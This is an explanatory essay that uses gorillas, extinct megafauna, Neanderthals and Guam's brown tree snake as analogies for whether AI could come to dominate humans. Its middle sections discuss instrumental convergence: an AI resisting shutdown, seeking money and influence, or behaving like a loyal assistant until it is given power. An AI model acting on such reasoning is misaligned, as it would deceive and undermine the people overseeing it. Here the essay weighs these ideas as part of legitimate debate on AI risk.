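There are two gorilla species, western and eastern, each with two subspecies. The table's estimates for the western subspecies come from Mongabay's *As human Ebola cases climb in DRC* (2026), the one for Grauer's gorillas from the Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas*, and the one for mountain gorillas from Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

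| Subspecies | Where they live | Latest estimate | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | Six countries in western central Africa | About 316,000 (2018) | Falling |
| Cross River | The border of Nigeria and Cameroon | Under 300 | Uncertain |
| Grauer's (eastern) | Eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | About 6,800 | Down about 60% in 20 years |
| Mountain (eastern) | The Virunga volcanoes and Bwindi, Uganda | 1,063 (2015 and 2018) | Rising |

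The numbers are rough. Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* that there were 362,000 western lowland gorillas in 2013, with a range of 303,000 to 460,000. They combined surveys of 59 sites, in which teams spent 61,000 person-days walking through forests and counting signs such as the nests that apes build each night, and used a statistical model to estimate numbers in unsurveyed forests. The 2013 estimate was 19% lower than the one for 2005, a loss of about 2.7% a year. At that rate, 316,000 would have remained in 2018, so the figure in the table looks like a projection rather than a new count. If the decline has continued at the same pace, there are now about 250,000.

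The estimated number of Grauer's gorillas rose from 3,800 to 6,800 because surveyors reached areas they had not been able to enter before. Tara Stoinski, who runs the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, warned in the fund's *New study suggests there may be more Grauer's gorillas than previously estimated* that the higher number did not mean the population had grown.

### Why most gorillas are declining

Hunting is the most widespread threat to gorillas, followed by logging, farming and mining, according to Berggorilla's *The APES Atlas*, which summarises reports from 70 sites. These threats make one another worse. Logging roads, for example, let hunters into forest they could not easily reach before. Strindberg and colleagues found that in areas without guards, gorillas became scarcer closer to roads, while in areas with guards they were slightly more common near roads.

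Killing gorillas is illegal in every country where they live, but laws do little without people to enforce them. About 59% of western lowland gorillas live in places without guards. Local custom matters too, since Strindberg and colleagues found more gorillas where people have a taboo against eating them.

Disease has sometimes killed gorillas much faster than hunting does. An Ebola outbreak near the Lossi sanctuary in the Republic of Congo killed about 5,000 of them in 2002 and 2003. Researchers there knew 143 gorillas individually, and 130 of them disappeared within four months. It is hard to blame human dominance for this, because nobody has established which animal normally carries the virus, and gorillas catch it from one another and from carcasses. People do pass other illnesses to gorillas, though, and can help contain outbreaks. Mongabay reports that during a human outbreak in 2026,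 park staff learned to recognise the signs of Ebola in gorillas and tried to keep infected people out of the forest.

### How mountain gorillas recovered

The Virunga volcanoes had some 250 gorillas in 1981 and nearly 400 by 2008. Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) explained the increase in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*. Rangers patrolled the whole forest, but the groups that had grown used to people, through years of visits by researchers and tourists, also received much closer attention. A separate team guarded each of these groups all day, and vets treated any member with a life-threatening injury or illness.

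Between 1967 and 2008, the closely guarded groups of gorillas grew by 4.1% a year, after adjusting for gorillas that moved between groups. The other groups, which lived in the same forest and had ordinary patrols, shrank by 0.7% a year. Vets treated gorillas 112 times, mostly for snare wounds and respiratory disease. If all the treated gorillas had died, the closely guarded groups would still have grown by 2.2% a year, so veterinary care accounts for at most 40% of the difference. The researchers attribute most of the rest to protection from poachers. Nobody assigned gorillas to the two kinds of group at random, but neither food supply nor group size explained the difference.

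Protecting the gorillas took enormous effort. The Virungas had more than 50 field staff for every 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average, and they removed more than 1,500 snares a year. Tourism paid for much of this work. In 2008, nearly 20,000 visitors to Rwanda's gorillas brought the park service about $8 million. Joward Baluku, a wildlife official in Uganda, told Xinhua in 2026 that early results from a new census showed the population had grown further. He credited conservation measures that include sharing tourism money with nearby communities, so that people there begin to regard gorillas as a source of income.

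Mountain gorillas survive partly through goodwill and partly because people will pay to see them, which gives those living nearby a reason to keep them alive. But the gorillas did not negotiate this arrangement, and they can't ask for better terms, such as more land.

### Depending on another species

In August 2026 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) published its first assessment of eastern gorillas' recovery. It scored each subspecies against a full recovery across its range around 1800. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) gives the scores as 25% for mountain gorillas and 15% for Grauer's gorillas. Even mountain gorillas, the more successful of the two, are therefore still a small population in a small part of their former range. The assessors expect that if conservation stopped, Grauer's gorillas would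 decline rapidly and mountain gorillas could quickly lose their recent gains.

Mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas belong to the same species, and there is no reason to think that either is more intelligent. Over the past two decades, the mountain gorilla population has grown while the Grauer's gorilla population has fallen by more than half, mainly because of what people did around them. Rwanda and Uganda guarded their mountain gorillas and earned money from them, while armed groups controlled mines across much of the Grauer's gorilla's range. Even there, numbers held roughly steady in a few forests, some of which local communities managed.

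Support can also disappear for reasons unrelated to gorillas. When the United States cut its foreign aid, conservation groups that relied on the money reduced their staff and programmes. Fighting in eastern Congo kept a veterinary team from monitoring gorillas in one national park for months. Still, some people are clearly committed to gorillas. More than 200 rangers have died on duty in Congo's Virunga National Park since 1925, and gunmen killed two more in May 2026.

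If humans came to depend on AI in this way, the AI's attitude to them would matter a great deal, and "dominated" would be too crude to describe the possible results. People might do well, but they would still be exposed to changes in priorities that they could not influence, or to conflicts between AI systems that had nothing to do with them. Gorillas have also been unusually lucky in appealing to the species that controls them. Robbins and colleagues point out that money spent on one endangered species is not available for others, and few of those others attract many tourists.

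### Apes did not make humans

Gorillas did not design or train humans, or test them before release. Gorillas are not the ancestors of humans either. Both descend from an earlier ape that was neither gorilla nor human and did not choose to produce either lineage. Carlsmith made a similar point about chimpanzees. Some people go further and hold that ape evolution is no evidence at all about AI. They think human power over apes is equally likely whether or not AI will dominate people, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

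The usual reply is that the comparison concerns the balance of power once the newcomer exists. How humans came about makes no difference to the safety of a gorilla facing a man with a rifle. Russell had already granted that the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans by accident, so he must have been aware of the objection.

An agent's history doesn't change how strong it is, but it can change how the agent uses its strength. Gorillas have fared very differently depending on what the people around them wanted. If designers can decide what an AI wants, they have an advantage that no ape had. They can also decline to build it. The gorilla example therefore shows what life can be like for the weaker party, but it provides very little evidence about how likely people are to become the weaker party. That depends a great deal on alignment, meaning whether people can make an AI's goals match their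 own.

### What ants could have asked for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had managed to align humans with their own interests, and asks whether the ants would be happy with the result. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

In the simplest scenario, humans build bridges for the ants' colony and spear anteaters, because ants understand bridges and anteaters. The humans never develop medicine, so they do not know what to do when a disease kills the colonies. In another, killing an anteater gives humans deep satisfaction, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and release them beside ant colonies for the pleasure of killing them. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

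Tighter rules prevent this but also prevent much of the help. Humans who can study freely but must keep to their usual tasks identify the fungus killing the ants, then return to building bridges without treating it. If they may only give information, they can point out food but can't explain infection. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the nest but may not make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

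The last two memoirs give humans much more freedom. In one, the only rule is that humans must not alter anything sacred to ants, above all the ant hill. They fill Mars and other planets with laboratories devoted to the safety of ants, while the ants stay on Earth because moving a hill would break the rule. In the other, humans try to do whatever ants would want if ants understood everything that humans understand. A council debates what that would be and concludes, with some dissent, that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the options would no longer be much like an ant.

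A designer's advantage would secure a lot here. In most of the memoirs, humans work hard for the ants, whereas most people do not work for gorillas. But it would not secure both control and the full benefit of humans' abilities. The vets in the Virungas are a real example of what the ants miss, because no gorilla could have asked for treatment for pneumonia. If gorillas had been able to limit humans to actions that gorillas understand, they would have lost the vets but avoided the guns, mines and logging roads. Most gorillas would probably have been better off. Conitzer allows that people might likewise settle for a limited form of alignment, provided they admit what they are giving up.

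He also calls the analogy "very much broken", because ants and humans both evolved while people make AI. A more serious doubt is whether people would be as far behind as ants. Nobody can teach an ant about infection, whereas people have language and keep learning things their ancestors could not have imagined. Conitzer suspects that some things are still beyond us, and cites quantum physics, which people find baffling even after a century. But people can sometimes check what they can't follow. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is far too long for anyone to follow in full, but computers checked every step. This works when people can state precisely what they want, as with a theorem, but they can't yet do that for a good future.

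Conitzer thinks that many alignment researchers are really picturing a more modest AI, one much faster than people or much better at engineering, but that people could still understand. Such an AI could still be very dangerous, but the methods that failed for the ants might work on it because people could follow enough of what it was doing to object.

### Whether a clever machine would want to rule

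Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected this line of thought in a 2023 social media post. He argued that intelligence has nothing to do with dominance. The smartest people do not generally rule over the rest, and they are often not the ones who want to. In his view, the urge to dominate evolved in species that live in hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. Orangutans, which are clever but solitary, lack it. He predicted that people will design AI to be like a politician's assistant who is smarter than their boss but has no wish to replace them. Humans would therefore remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda.

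Being intelligent is different from wanting to be in charge. Orangutans are an imperfect example of this because adult males fight over females, but orangutans do not form a hierarchy as chimpanzees do.

His argument is much weaker for gorillas. People took over the gorillas' forests for meat, timber, farmland and metals, not out of an urge to outrank gorillas. During the Virunga study, people killed 26 of the closely watched gorillas, three of them in snares that poachers had set for other animals. Butterick expects that an AI could dominate people in the same way, with no more feeling for them than a tornado has for the houses it destroys. If so, an AI's lack of desire to take over is little reassurance.

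Instrumental convergence turns this into a general argument. Suppose a company tells an AI to increase its profits over the next ten years. The AI can't do this if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running. Money, computers and influence would all help as well. The same is true if the goal is to cure a disease or to prove theorems. An AI could therefore seek power without any drive to dominate, simply because power is useful for whatever else it is trying to do. (It might also acquire selfish drives of its own if people let AI systems evolve.)

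The argument applies only to an AI that plans ahead and cares more about results in the world than about staying within the limits people set. An AI that answers a question and then stops has little use for power. Even for an AI with long-term goals, seizing power is risky, and asking for what it needs may be easier.

LeCun's critics also dislike his comparison with a loyal assistant, because dictators have often started out as one. An AI whose goals conflicted with its owners' goals might do best by being helpful and waiting for people to give it more responsibility. For a time, it would behave just like a loyal one. This is a fair warning against trusting good behaviour too easily, but it also means that good behaviour can hardly ever count against the critics' suspicion, which should bother them.

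Both sides rely on assumptions they haven't shown to be true. LeCun's claim that "we will design AI" to be the assistant he describes is an engineering forecast, and he gave no method for achieving it. His critics assume that AI systems will have lasting goals that conflict with human ones, and that whichever side better predicts the results of its actions will win the conflict. Human history only partly supports that last assumption, because much of humanity's power came from tools and knowledge that took thousands of years to accumulate.

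### How persuasive people find the comparison

In 2024 AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans to find out how persuasive various arguments about AI risk were. Each person first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. The average answer was 24% and the median 11%. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. One of the eleven was a control, which the pollsters presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity, although it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to making music.

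In the main poll of 500 people, 65% did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, for example because AI gives people catastrophic tools. The second species argument came in the next group, along with other arguments about dangerous new agents. The music argument was third from last at raising estimates but was rated the third most compelling, perhaps because people agreed that AI would make a lot of music.

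The pollsters called the work "small and scrappy" and had limited trust in the results. If the 500 people were divided evenly, only about 45 read each argument, which is too few to rank the arguments with any confidence. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

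The argument from expert opinion did worst, although people who worry about AI use it constantly. The argument was that experts put the risk at around 5%. Many readers had started with a higher number, so they may have lowered their estimates because they believed it.

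## Neanderthals and large mammals: species lost as humans spread

Gorillas have so far survived human dominance, but most of the largest land animals have not. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that lived within the past 129,000 years. Only 11 survived to AD 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two wild relatives of cattle. The other 46 included mammoths, giant ground sloths and *Diprotodon*, a huge relative of the wombat.

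The table counts lost mammals of every size but excludes sea mammals and species that lived only on islands. It includes species that disappeared from one continent but survived on another.

| Continent | Species lost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 63 of 532 | Mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| North America | 60 of 855 | Starting 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, a few as late as 5,000 |
| South America | 65 of 1,268 | As in North America |
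| Eurasia | 53 of 1,485 | Between 60,000 and 5,000 years ago, varying by region |
| Africa | 29 of 1,153 | Spread over a longer period |

Few of the lost species were small, and Australia lost every land species of 50 kg or more. The extinctions roughly followed the spread of *Homo sapiens*, which had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago and the Americas much later. Madagascar and New Zealand, among the last large islands people settled, lost their giant birds only about 1,000 and 600 years ago. Africa and southern Asia, where humans and their relatives had lived longest, lost the least. Animals there may have had time to adapt to hunters, or the most vulnerable species may have died out earlier.

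### Separating hunters from climate

The last ice age also ended during this period, so the rough match between extinctions and human arrival doesn't settle the cause. Researchers have tried to separate the two factors by comparing what share of its large mammals each region lost, how much its climate changed, and how long humans or their relatives had lived there. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variation in losses each factor explains. Africa and South America, for example, went through similar changes in climate, but South America lost far more species. California and southern Australia had fairly stable climates and still suffered severe losses. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) concluded that *Homo sapiens* had an "overriding impact", and Svenning and colleagues report that other global studies give climate a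 small or negligible role. These models include many regions but only a few separate human arrivals, so they have fewer independent cases than regions.

Severe ice ages have come roughly every 100,000 years for the past million years, and none before the last removed large animals in this way. Elephants and their extinct relatives lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, until about 10,000 years ago.

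Lake mud gives more precise dates because it preserves the spores of fungi that grow on the dung of large plant-eaters. A fall in the number of spores shows when the animals became scarce. In eastern North America, the spores declined before the sudden cold spell that some researchers had blamed for the animals' disappearance. In Australia, they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was changing little.

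*Determinants of loss of mammal species during the Late Quaternary 'megafauna' extinctions* (Johnson, 2002) compared the species that died out with those that survived in nine groups of mammals, including kangaroos, cats, deer and lemurs. Heavier species were at greater risk in every group, but the weight at which the risk of extinction passed 50% ranged from 8 kg for lemurs to 386 kg for cattle and antelopes. The birth rate at that weight was nearly the same in all nine groups, about one offspring per female per year. Large animals therefore seem to have died out because they bred slowly, rather than because hunters preferred them.

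Johnson also found 29 slow-breeding species that had survived. Among those under 100 kg, 68% lived in trees, compared with 23% of the extinct species. This makes sense if the danger came from people hunting on the ground by day, and is harder to explain by climate. However, the birth rates of extinct species are estimated from living relatives. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* (2021) also found that slow breeding did not predict the order in which species disappeared from Australia and New Guinea.

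### Where researchers still disagree

*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers on the extinctions. Of these, 82 mainly blamed people, 82 mainly blamed climate and 71 blamed both, while most of the rest named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals blamed people more often than climate (36% against 17%), while those in journals of Quaternary science, which covers the ice ages, blamed climate more often (31% against 15%).

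A count of papers doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, and the papers disagree partly because they cover different regions. Global studies overwhelmingly attribute the extinctions to people, while studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly attribute them to climate. Both could be right about their own subject, since mammoths and woolly rhinoceroses lived in the cold north, but most of the 134 lost species over 100 kg lived in temperate or tropical places.

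The woolly rhinoceros may be the best example of an extinction caused by climate rather than humans. Guðjónsdóttir, Lord and colleagues (2026), in *Genome Shows no Recent Inbreeding in Near-Extinction Woolly Rhinoceros Sample*, sequenced a genome from rhinoceros meat found in the stomach of a wolf puppy that died in Siberia about 14,400 years ago. The species disappears from the fossil record only a few centuries later. Animals in a small, dwindling population usually show signs of inbreeding, but this one was no more inbred than two rhinoceroses that lived thousands of years earlier. The researchers infer that the species collapsed quickly, probably because the climate was warming.

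Fordham, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *52,000 years of woolly rhinoceros population dynamics reveal extinction mechanisms*, had simulated a much slower decline, in which cold and light hunting left the animals in scattered patches of poor habitat. The new genome is hard to reconcile with a long decline in that part of Siberia. But more than one thing could have caused a sudden collapse, and the genome can't show what did.

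Nogués-Bravo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2008), in *Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth*, attribute the extinction to both climate change and hunting. They estimate that about 90% of the mammoth's range in Eurasia became unsuitable between 42,000 and 6,000 years ago, and that hunters killed off the remaining mammoths. Their figures make climate look less important than that. The area with the best climate for mammoths was even smaller 126,000 years ago, at 0.3 million square kilometres compared with 0.8 million in the later contraction. Mammoths survived the earlier contraction but died out after the later one, when modern humans were spreading north.

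### How light hunting can end a species

Suppose a region has 100,000 large animals, and births can exceed natural deaths by at most 1% a year. Hunters then kill 1.5% of the animals each year. Even if the animals always breed as fast as they can, their numbers fall by 0.5% a year, so that after t years the population is:

N(t) = 100,000 × 0.995^t

About 61,000 animals remain after a century, 8,200 after 500 years and 670 after 1,000 years. Someone who hunted for 40 years would see an 18% decline, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of a few bad winters.

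The same hunting would barely affect a fast-breeding species. In the standard model of a population with limited room, numbers settle at K × (1 − h/r), where K is the number the land can support, h is the yearly death rate from hunting and r is the fastest rate at which the population can grow. If r is 20% and h is 1.5%, the population settles at 92.5% of K. If h is greater than r, as it is for the slow breeders, the population shrinks until it dies out.

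Extinction comes much sooner if the hunters kill a fixed number of animals each year instead of a fixed share. At 1,500 kills a year, the 100,000 animals are gone in about 110 years, because 1,500 is a growing share of those left. People might keep killing that many if they lived mainly on plants and small game, since their own numbers wouldn't fall as the large animals became rare.

For a human population of 10,000, this comes to 1.5 kills a year for every ten people. Brook and Johnson (2006), in *Selective hunting of juveniles as a cause of the imperceptible overkill*, got a similar figure for *Diprotodon*. In their model, killing one or two young animals a year for every ten people was enough to end the species within centuries, a process they call "all but imperceptible" to anyone living through it. Nogués-Bravo and colleagues calculated that a sparse, weakened mammoth population could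 have died out if humans killed one mammoth per person every 200 years, or one every eight years for a band of 25 people.

John Alroy simulated the North American extinctions in 2001, and his model correctly predicted the fate of 32 of 41 species, according to Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction*. He told UC Santa Barbara's news service that the extinctions took about 1,000 years, too long for the hunters to realise what was happening. What the hunters realised is a guess, and people sometimes did notice. Māori have an old saying that compares a loss to the loss of the moa, the giant bird that their ancestors hunted to extinction in New Zealand.

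A decline can also be slow at first and then sudden. The main scenario in Surovell's *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (2026) begins with 100 people arriving among 100,000 camel-sized animals. The human population grows by up to 1% a year towards a limit of 10,000, and each person kills 0.75 animals a year. The animals can replace at most 3,500 losses a year, and the hunters take about 450 years to exceed that number. The last animal dies 514 years after people arrive. Only the last two or three generations would have seen a collapse, after many generations of gradual decline.

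Surovell assumes that hunting caused the extinction, so the simulation can't show that it did, but it does help explain why the evidence is so poor. He drew 30 random dates from the simulated animal remains and 30 from the human sites, and in more than half of the runs the animals seemed to have died out before people arrived. Some archaeologists object that a theory that predicts its own lack of evidence is very hard to refute. That is a good reason to rely more on the comparisons between regions and species than on the few known kill sites.

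### The disappearance of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the nearest precedent for one kind of intelligent being succeeding another. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, and their brains were as large as ours. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* (2021) reports that modern humans had begun to spread through Europe 3,000 to 5,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared, which is at least 100 generations.

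Neanderthals and modern humans interbred, and people whose ancestry lies outside Africa get about 2–3% of that ancestry from Neanderthals. Geneticists can estimate when this happened because each generation reshuffles its inherited DNA, cutting the Neanderthal stretches into shorter pieces. After t generations, a stretch averages about 100/t centimorgans (a unit of distance along a chromosome). Very short stretches are hard to detect and measure, so dates estimated from living people's DNA are imprecise. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* (2021) cites an early estimate of 37,000 to 86,000 years ago.

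Ancient genomes are more useful for dating when modern humans interbred with Neanderthals because they come from people who lived closer to the event. The genome of a man who lived in Siberia 45,000 years ago gave a date of 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024) used genomes from even earlier settlers of Europe and dated the main period of interbreeding to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. Some people also interbred with Neanderthals later. One man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor fewer than ten generations back.

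The late Neanderthals whose DNA has been recovered show no sign of recent modern human ancestry. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) tested ten individuals who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. If they had had modern human ancestors since the two groups first met, their genomes should have contained several stretches of modern human DNA longer than 1 centimorgan, but the longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans.

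### Whether intelligence decided it

Researchers have proposed that Neanderthals lost a competition for food and territory, that a harsh and unstable climate killed them, that there were too few of them to last, or that modern humans absorbed them. Several of these causes could have combined. For example, a cold spell could have broken a small population into isolated groups, and modern humans could then have taken the best hunting grounds.

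Absorption into modern human groups explains the Neanderthal DNA in living people. The ten late Neanderthals are evidence against this having happened in their own communities, but Neanderthals who joined modern human groups, or whose children did, would have left no trace in the groups they came from. Climate alone can't easily explain the Neanderthals' disappearance, because they had lived through earlier cold periods.

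Neanderthals were so few that their extinction can be explained without assuming that modern humans had a large advantage. *Living on the edge* (2019) simulated three linked Neanderthal populations using birth and death rates from hunter-gatherers and great apes. With average rates, the whole population had a 20% chance of dying out within 10,000 years even if nothing changed. A drop of less than 3% in births among young women was enough to cause extinction in that time, and a drop of about 8% caused it within 4,000 years. As with the large mammals, a small but sustained change could lead to extinction, though in this case no killing was needed. The model shows that such a decline was possible but does not establish that it happened.

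It has not been established that superior intelligence caused these losses. Neanderthals could kill very large animals too. Svenning and colleagues suggest that modern humans did far more damage to wildlife because they lived at higher densities and had a different culture. Modern humans also didn't always prevail over Neanderthals. They lived in what is now Israel roughly 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals occupied the area later. A woman whose 45,000-year-old skull was found in Czechia belonged to one of the first modern human populations in Europe, which seems to have left no descendants among later Europeans or Asians.

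Still, bad luck doesn't explain the whole pattern well. Every other kind of human died out, in Asia as well as in Europe, which suggests that modern humans had some advantage. It could have been greater intelligence, but it could equally have been more surviving children, wider trading networks or a larger stock of shared techniques.

### What an AI could repeat

Writers on AI often use extinct species to argue that an AI could destroy people without hating them. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark gave the example of the West African black rhinoceros, which people wiped out because they had other uses for its horns and habitat. Ice-age hunters may be a better example, since they may not have known they were driving species extinct. But the rhinoceros example is still useful, because conservationists knew the animal was disappearing and couldn't save it.

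*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, identifies four sources of danger: malicious use, organisational accidents, rogue AIs, and a race that pushes people to deploy unsafe AI although this is in nobody's interest. The loss of the large mammals resembles this race, because a band that spared a mammoth went without the meat, and its neighbours could still kill the animal.

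Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article, also bases its warning on competition. It describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer do useful work. One is devoted to keeping its people happy, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may conquer the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people. This argument holds even if the AI isn't hostile, but only if nobody can stop the competition. Governments can at least try to agree to stop it, whereas ice-age hunters had no way to make an agreement covering a whole continent.

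A slow, unnoticed loss is a reasonable model for people gradually handing over decisions to AI. If human influence shrank by half a percent a year, no single year would seem like the time to object. Such a loss is a poor model for the takeover within three years that Paul Christiano fears.

It is also a poor model for killing. Hunter-gatherer women typically have a child every three or four years, well below the birth rate below which Johnson found a high risk of extinction. But an extra death rate of 1.5% would now mean more than 120 million deaths a year, about twice the current number from all causes, and nobody would mistake that for normal variation. A long fall in births would be much easier to overlook or accept.

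Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals, so each had a direct reason to want the other's land. The Scientific American article raises the hope that machines might leave Earth to people because they don't need oxygen or food. But machines do need electricity, metals and space for their equipment, and Earth already has power stations and mines. Mammoths competed with people for very little, but they still died out because people had a use for them.

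Neanderthals had children with the modern humans who succeeded them, and some of their DNA survives in billions of people. An AI could not interbreed with humans, though it could inherit what they have written.

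## Invasive species as a model for AI

People have carried thousands of species around the world, and some have driven local wildlife extinct, as early hunters did with large mammals. Their great advantage as precedents is that there are many of them, so biologists can count how often newcomers fail as well as how often they succeed.

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, published the fullest count of alien species in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023). The summary reports that people have introduced more than 37,000 species that now maintain themselves in new regions. Biologists record about 200 more alien species each year. Alien species are called invasive if they also spread and do harm. Researchers have documented harm from more than 3,500, or nearly one in ten. The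 share ranges from 6% of established alien plants to 22% of established alien invertebrates. Invasive species helped to cause 60% of recorded extinctions worldwide and were the only known cause of 16%. Islands accounted for 90% of the extinctions in which invasive species played a major part.

### How an invasion works

Muskrats went through every stage of an invasion in Europe. People brought them from North America for their fur (transport), and in 1905 five escaped from a farm near Prague (introduction). They bred in the wild (establishment) and, according to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, took less than three decades to invade the whole continent (spread). Their burrows damage riverbanks and dykes (harm).

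When the biologist John Skellam plotted the square root of the area the muskrats occupied against time, the points lay on a straight line, as they would if the edge of the range moved outwards by the same distance every year. A circle whose radius grows by v kilometres a year covers πv²t² square kilometres after t years, so its area is four times as large after 20 years as after 10.

It is much less clear why some newcomers succeed and others don't. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* sorts 39 hypotheses. A popular one is that newcomers do well because they leave their predators, parasites and diseases behind. Species that people release repeatedly probably also have a better chance, because a single small group can die in one storm or fail to find mates. A newcomer may also find an unfilled niche, a way of living that no resident species uses. Where the niches are full,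 residents may resist by eating the newcomers, infecting them or getting to the food first.

Jeschke et al. (2012) reviewed the evidence for six hypotheses about biological invasions. The hypothesis that invaders succeed because they have left their enemies behind had better support than the hypothesis that resident species resist them, but support for all six had declined over time. A species' success in one place is also a poor guide to how it will do in another. Roy and colleagues give the example of the sea walnut, a comb jelly that helped to destroy the Black Sea's anchovy stocks by eating the plankton that anchovies live on. It did no comparable damage in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

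Some invasive species spread at once, while others stay rare for decades. Sometimes they start spreading only after a later change, such as the arrival of an animal that carries their seeds or the loss of a competitor. But a lag doesn't require such a change, because steady exponential growth from a few individuals goes unnoticed for a long time.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

Guam is a US island of 541 square kilometres in the western Pacific, and the nearest larger island is more than 1,700 km away. Its native birds had no experience of a snake that could hunt them. The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably on cargo ships from New Guinea, according to the US Geological Survey page *What is the brown treesnake?*. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* puts the number of founding snakes at ten or fewer, possibly one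 pregnant female.

In the 1960s wildlife officials noticed that the southern third of Guam had no birds. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) describes how the empty zone spread north until it covered two thirds of the island by the end of the 1970s. By 1985 most bird species were gone or confined to small pockets at the northern tip.

The leading explanations were disease and pesticides. Guam's wildlife agency hired Julie Savidge, a bird pathologist, to find the disease, but she found no sign of one. She concluded that the snake was responsible, because birds had disappeared from each part of the island around the time snakes spread there. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) also reports an experiment with bird-baited traps. Snakes took an exceptional number of the bait birds where wild birds had declined, and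 few or none where wild birds were stable.

Some ornithologists didn't believe her when she presented the idea in 1983, because snakes elsewhere are usually too scarce and breed too slowly to wipe out their prey. But introduced birds had declined on Guam along with the native ones, and similar nearby islands without brown tree snakes had kept their birds. Rodda and colleagues say that the number of snakes finally convinced many of the sceptics. The snakes peaked at about 100 per hectare, whereas large snakes that live away from water and dens reach at most 10. Even on generous assumptions, Guam's forests had held only about 26 birds per hectare, or one for every four snakes.

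These numbers also show how an invasion can stay hidden. Ten snakes would have to double 19 times to reach 5.4 million, or 100 per hectare across the whole island. After nine doublings, nearly half the time if the rate is steady, there would be about 5,000, or one for every ten hectares. They would be hard to find because this snake hunts at night and looks like a vine.

*Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003) found that snakes had severely affected 22 of Guam's 25 resident bird species and had probably eliminated 12 of them as breeding birds. At one forest site, declines of 90% or more took an average of 1.6 years. Birds were most likely to survive if they could nest and roost where snakes were uncommon. Large birds lasted longer than small ones, but their size did not prevent their loss.

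Island Conservation (2025) reports that ten of Guam's 12 native forest birds are gone and that the other two are too rare to fill their former role in the forest. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* reports that one of these two, the Micronesian starling, had a small population at the time of the study on an air base where people trap the snakes. The Guam kingfisher exists only because people caught the last wild ones in the 1980s and bred them in captivity.

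The damage spread beyond birds. Six of the 12 native lizard species disappeared from the main island, and the snake probably kills young fruit bats when their mothers leave them to feed. About 70% of the native tree species in Guam's main type of forest rely mostly on birds to spread their seeds, and fewer new trees are now becoming established. Snake bites have also sent more than 160 people to hospital, typically sleeping babies under six months old, though nobody is known to have died. Snakes climbing power lines can cause short circuits. USGS's *Guam power lines and brown treesnakes are an electric mix* reports that they cause hundreds of outages a year, but Discover Wildlife reports that the power company counted only 44 in 2025.

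Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems*, explain how introduced snakes could wipe out native birds on Guam without starving first as the birds grew scarce. People had also introduced other prey, from places where animals had evolved alongside snakes. These species kept up their numbers and fed the snakes while the native animals died out.

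The snakes also thrived despite inbreeding, which should have held them back. In July 2026, researchers found more than 19,000 places in the snake's genome where stretches of DNA differ because of duplications, deletions or rearrangements. Many of these are in genes for immunity and smell. University at Buffalo's *How an invasive snake took over Guam* (2026) suggests that this variety may have helped, although nobody knows whether it arose before or after the snakes reached Guam.

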